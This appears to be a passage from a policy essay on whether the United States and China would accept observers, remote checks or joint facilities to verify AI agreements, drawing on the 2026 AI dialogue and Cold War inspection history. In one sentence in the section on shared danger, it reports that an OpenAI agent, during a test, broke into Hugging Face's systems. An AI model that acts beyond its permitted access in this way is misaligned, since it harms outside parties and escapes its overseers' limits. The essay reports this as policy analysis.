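Most of the visitors in this design could be hardware technicians, who are easier to find than leading AI researchers and would take home fewer research secrets. But technicians could do little to detect a mislabeled project. For the few projects where purpose matters most, the two sides would still need a foreign colleague on the team.

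## Would the United States and China accept such an arrangement?

Both governments would have to agree even to visits by technicians. As of early December 2026, neither has publicly offered to admit the other's observers to an AI laboratory or to set up a joint one. But they have resumed talks on AI, which give some idea of what each might consider.

### What they agreed in 2026

Earlier talks between the two countries on AI achieved little. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Watson (2024), in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, listed officials from six Chinese state and party bodies. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's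 delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The best-known result was the two presidents' agreement in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement first, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the American side initially confirmed it only informally.

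The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for this (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

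The White House also promised another meeting of the dialogue by November. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official talks have come to exempt research, because such tests include dangerous-capability research, but exchanging advice about tests is a much smaller step than observing each other's tests.

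Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the military pledge, but quotes Xi as wanting AI that always stays under human control and closer coordination against AI safety risks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither he nor Xinhua described a separate second session of experts. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

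None of these promises requires a government to admit foreign inspectors, and it could break most of them without the other side finding out.

### American opposition

Trump says publicly that limits on AI would help China, and he has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins". Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that in September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". His Treasury secretary was proposing the incident channel that same week, so Trump's speeches are an imperfect guide to what his government will sign.

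Bessent wants the dialogue, but he also says the best defense against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. On this view, an observer who helped Chinese companies catch up would make the United States less safe. The White House was reluctant in September to let even British testers see new American models first, and Congress has barred Chinese citizens from the national security laboratories. A proposal to admit Chinese observers would meet even stronger opposition.

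*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials support AI talks with China because they offer Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win over skeptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse observers.

### Chinese views on inspection and sovereignty

Chinese officials sound more favorable to cooperation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in May that the two countries should work together on both developing and governing AI. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in September that the need for cooperation was growing, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

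China's tone changes when the proposal comes with limits on China. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep restricting China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning about "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organization that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Beijing would probably judge an inspection scheme partly by whether it came with chip controls.

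Chinese scholars have suggested more limited steps. One quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises simulating AI accidents, shared terminology and a channel for reporting incidents. The exercises would bring together experts from both countries, but none of her suggestions involves inspection. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies center, says the lack of a clear public agenda, apparently on Beijing's part, has let the United States shape much of the discussion. China may therefore not have settled its position on observers.

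China has accepted inspection in other fields, so it does not reject it on principle. It admits chemical weapons inspectors, and in 2002 it brought into force an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency. During the 1996 negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban, China objected to inspections triggered by another country's spying and wanted them to be hard to approve. The final text requires 30 votes from a 51-member council to approve an inspection, while an earlier draft required only a simple majority.

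In each of these cases an international organization sends the inspectors, under rules that apply to many countries. China has been much less willing to open its weapons programs to the United States directly. It has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its own arsenal is far smaller. Chinese experts often argue that openness harms the weaker side more. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. A resident observer could likewise lose access over a dispute unrelated to AI.

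### What the companies have endorsed

Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the Security Council in September. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

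These statements matter because a company that objected to inspectors could delay them through the courts and Congress. Amodei's second step would be hard to carry out without checks of some kind on companies like his own. But endorsing verification between governments is much easier than letting a Chinese official work inside the company, and neither proposal, as reported, goes that far. Both companies restrict access to their services in China and describe the American lead as a matter of national security. Other companies may oppose even the general idea. Roytburg cites Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as a sign that the industry is not united behind the two chief executives.

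### How far could the two governments go?

Choussat and Khoja, who proposed Whole-Lab Inspection, expect shared danger to make mutual inspection acceptable. If both governments come to believe that a badly controlled AI system could harm them wherever it is built, each has a reason to let the other inspect its labs. Events in 2026 tested this idea a little. During a test that summer, an OpenAI agent reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive said his team fought it off with a downloadable Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked their defensive work. The two governments responded to incidents of this kind with a warning channel but no inspections.

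Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, expects less. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now". He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two countries would share some knowledge of new threats and how to test for them. He also favors exchanging techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If the technical details seemed too risky to share, experts could discuss general approaches.

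Sheehan argues that technical talks can be useful even without trust. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a certain risk, the Americans couldn't simply believe them, but a long technical conversation often shows whether people have thought hard about a problem. That would help each side avoid assuming that the other is racing ahead without precautions. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a conversation that draws on seven years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, a speaker named Edelman similarly says that such a dialogue rests on mutual interest.

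Parallel safety would make observers less necessary. Without a binding limit on AI development, there is no exemption to abuse, so a visitor to the hacking laboratory would have no violation to look for and would instead be learning how the other side works. Sheehan's approach therefore suits the present, when no ban exists, better than it suits the agreement that the drafts propose. He accepts that it might not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Researchers who already knew each other would then have a head start.

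Others think the governments should already be discussing limits. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use the September dialogue to discuss the pace of development and sharing research. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by ABC News, thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but said Trump and Xi could create political space just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. The two leaders have since made roughly that acknowledgement.

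*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, looks for intermediate steps. Its twelve Western and Chinese authors examine how broad safety goals could become specific claims that somebody can check, and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that finding an arrangement both governments would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Still, it is encouraging that Chinese and Western experts could write a paper together on checking each other's countries, a subject that the official statements have so far avoided.

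### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks are a good test of whether shared danger is enough. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban in 1958. The United States at one point wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. By February the Americans had come down to seven, and the talks stalled there.

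The difference between three and seven inspections was smaller than it looked. Suppose instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year, 5 of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and recognized every test site they visited. Three inspections would have had about a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven about a 31% chance. Either number would have left plenty of doubt, although inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

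Domestic politics made the gap hard to close. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he believed the Americans would agree to that number. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and senators already thought seven was too few. Either leader would have looked weak if he had made another concession.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for emergencies. In August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, because each could detect the banned kinds of test without entering the other's territory. Both then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty, all of them underground.

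Governments in 2026 have also begun with a hotline, and an AI agreement could easily follow the rest of this pattern. The two countries might ban large training runs, which they can detect with instruments and satellites, and leave small experiments unchecked. Exempt research would then be like underground nuclear testing, a permitted activity that neither side could watch and both might expand.

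### Why the Soviet answer changed

By December 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted resident American monitors at Votkinsk. The danger of nuclear war was no greater than in 1962, so something other than increased danger must have led the Soviets to accept them.

The most important difference was probably the leader. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons, and thought secrecy was doing his country more harm than good. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 strengthened his case. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, and its silence embarrassed it abroad. Within five months it had signed a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents.

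Smaller steps also preceded the missile treaty. In July 1986 American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That September, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to inspections of large military exercises. Each country had to accept up to three inspections a year if they met the rules. American officers carried out their first inspection near Minsk in August 1987. Soviet generals had therefore seen short visits by foreign inspectors before the treaty allowed some inspectors to stay.

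Inspectors' access had also narrowed. In 1963 they could have asked to dig near a tremor almost anywhere in the country, while at Votkinsk they watched a single factory from outside.

This history only partly supports Choussat and Khoja. Danger led the two governments to talk in 1963, and an accident helped to change Soviet policy in 1986, but neither was enough to open the Soviet Union until a leader had decided that secrecy did more harm than good. An AI disaster might lead to similar openness, but it might also make governments more secretive if one blamed the other, or if the damaged country decided that it needed stronger AI to defend itself.

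### Leader and follower

The leading and trailing states would want different things from an agreement. A halt mostly helps the leader by preserving its lead, while the follower gains more from an exchange of observers because it has more to learn. These effects partly cancel out, and which is larger depends on the type of arrangement.

In an invented example, resident observers let the follower learn secrets worth 12 points and the leader learn secrets worth 4, and each side loses what the other gains. With remote checks, the follower learns secrets worth 1 point and the leader learns nothing. In both cases, the leader gains 5 points from the halt and the follower loses 5. Each side also gains 10 points from the reduced danger if the governments take the danger seriously, and 2 if they do not. With observers and serious concern, for example, the leader gets 10 + 4 − 12 + 5 = 7 points.

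| Arrangement | Gain from reduced danger | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident observers | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Resident observers | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Remote checks | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Remote checks | 2 | 6 | −2 |

If both governments take the danger seriously, both gain from a halt, whether it is checked by foreign observers or only remotely. If they don't, the country ahead in AI refuses observers, and the country behind refuses a halt with only remote checks. The United States, which is ahead, is therefore likely to prefer arrangements that reveal little, and China might ask for more access than the Americans want to give.

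China would lose more by revealing some of its secrets than the United States would gain by learning them. Bessent says that China is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own, and that it is probably many years behind. An observer who counted chips in Shanghai could find out whether this is true. The same observer might also find restricted American chips that had reached China illegally, and American prosecutors would want their serial numbers. A Chinese laboratory would probably want a promise that observers would not use what they saw to enforce export controls.

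Chips could also be part of a bargain. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen. Looser controls are among Xi's main requests. In the example, the United States could offer enough chips to make up the 5 points that China loses from a halt. Sheehan opposes any such trade, arguing that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. That seems right about research, which depends on effort and honesty, but less convincing about access, since a reluctant government can still grant it and the other side can see whether it has. The stronger objection is that more chips would make a hidden program easier, unless the agreement tracked every chip sold under it.

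### The arrangements in order of acceptability

The ranking below is a judgment about which arrangements the two governments would accept, from easiest to hardest. It is not based on how much each arrangement would detect.

| | Arrangement | Main reason to accept | Most likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint work on verification tools | It reveals little about anyone's models | The partner might plant a hidden flaw |
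| 2 | Remote checks | Only agreed answers leave the laboratory | Neither side trusts the other's chips |
| 3 | Short visits | The host can prepare, and the visitors go home | The visitors might be spies |
| 4 | Resident observers | Each side gets the same rights | Observers learn more every month |
| 5 | Joint staffing | Both sides share the results | Foreigners learn the methods and can block projects |
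| 6 | International facility | Nobody else may do the research | Each state gives up its own dangerous research |

Joint work on verification tools comes first partly because the two countries have done something similar. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated a system together in Beijing. The program ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. So even the easiest arrangement on the list can fail for reasons unrelated to the work. University researchers could start without a treaty, which would give governments less to lose if the project went wrong.

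Remote checks could be the second most acceptable option and still start later than visits, because the equipment isn't ready and technicians would have to install it. The first visits might therefore be for installation, and officials could present them at home as maintenance. China might prefer inspectors from an international body, as it has in other fields, while the United States would probably want its own people. Mixed teams would be one way to settle this.

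The biggest step is probably from the third arrangement, short visits, to the fourth, resident observers. A host can put sensitive work away before a short visit, and a president can approve one without asking Congress to change much. Resident observers need visas, lasting permission and legal protection, and opponents in both capitals could attack their presence for as long as they stayed. The place matters as much as the length of stay. Washington would more easily accept a resident Chinese observer at a government testing center that works only on downloadable models than a two-day Chinese visit to OpenAI.

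Joint staffing is less acceptable than resident observers because foreign staff would have the same access as observers, could also veto work, and would keep the skills they learned. Bessent could hardly defend it while arguing that American companies must stay ahead. Chinese officials would also find it difficult to accept, because they would be letting an American stop a Chinese security project.

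An international facility with a monopoly on testing dangerous AI skills would be the hardest arrangement for the two governments to accept. Each would have to stop such testing in its own laboratories, including the tests its security agencies use to prepare for attacks, and rely on a site it doesn't control. The Soviet Union rejected a similar monopoly under the Baruch Plan, and the American government would have at least as much reason to refuse one now.

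A small shared laboratory without a monopoly would be much easier for both governments to accept, perhaps ranking just after short visits. Each side would bring only the models and methods it was willing to share, and could keep its own program. A few dozen researchers in a third country could begin by working with downloadable models and testing monitoring tools. Neither government would have to admit a rival to an existing laboratory, and either could leave without losing much.
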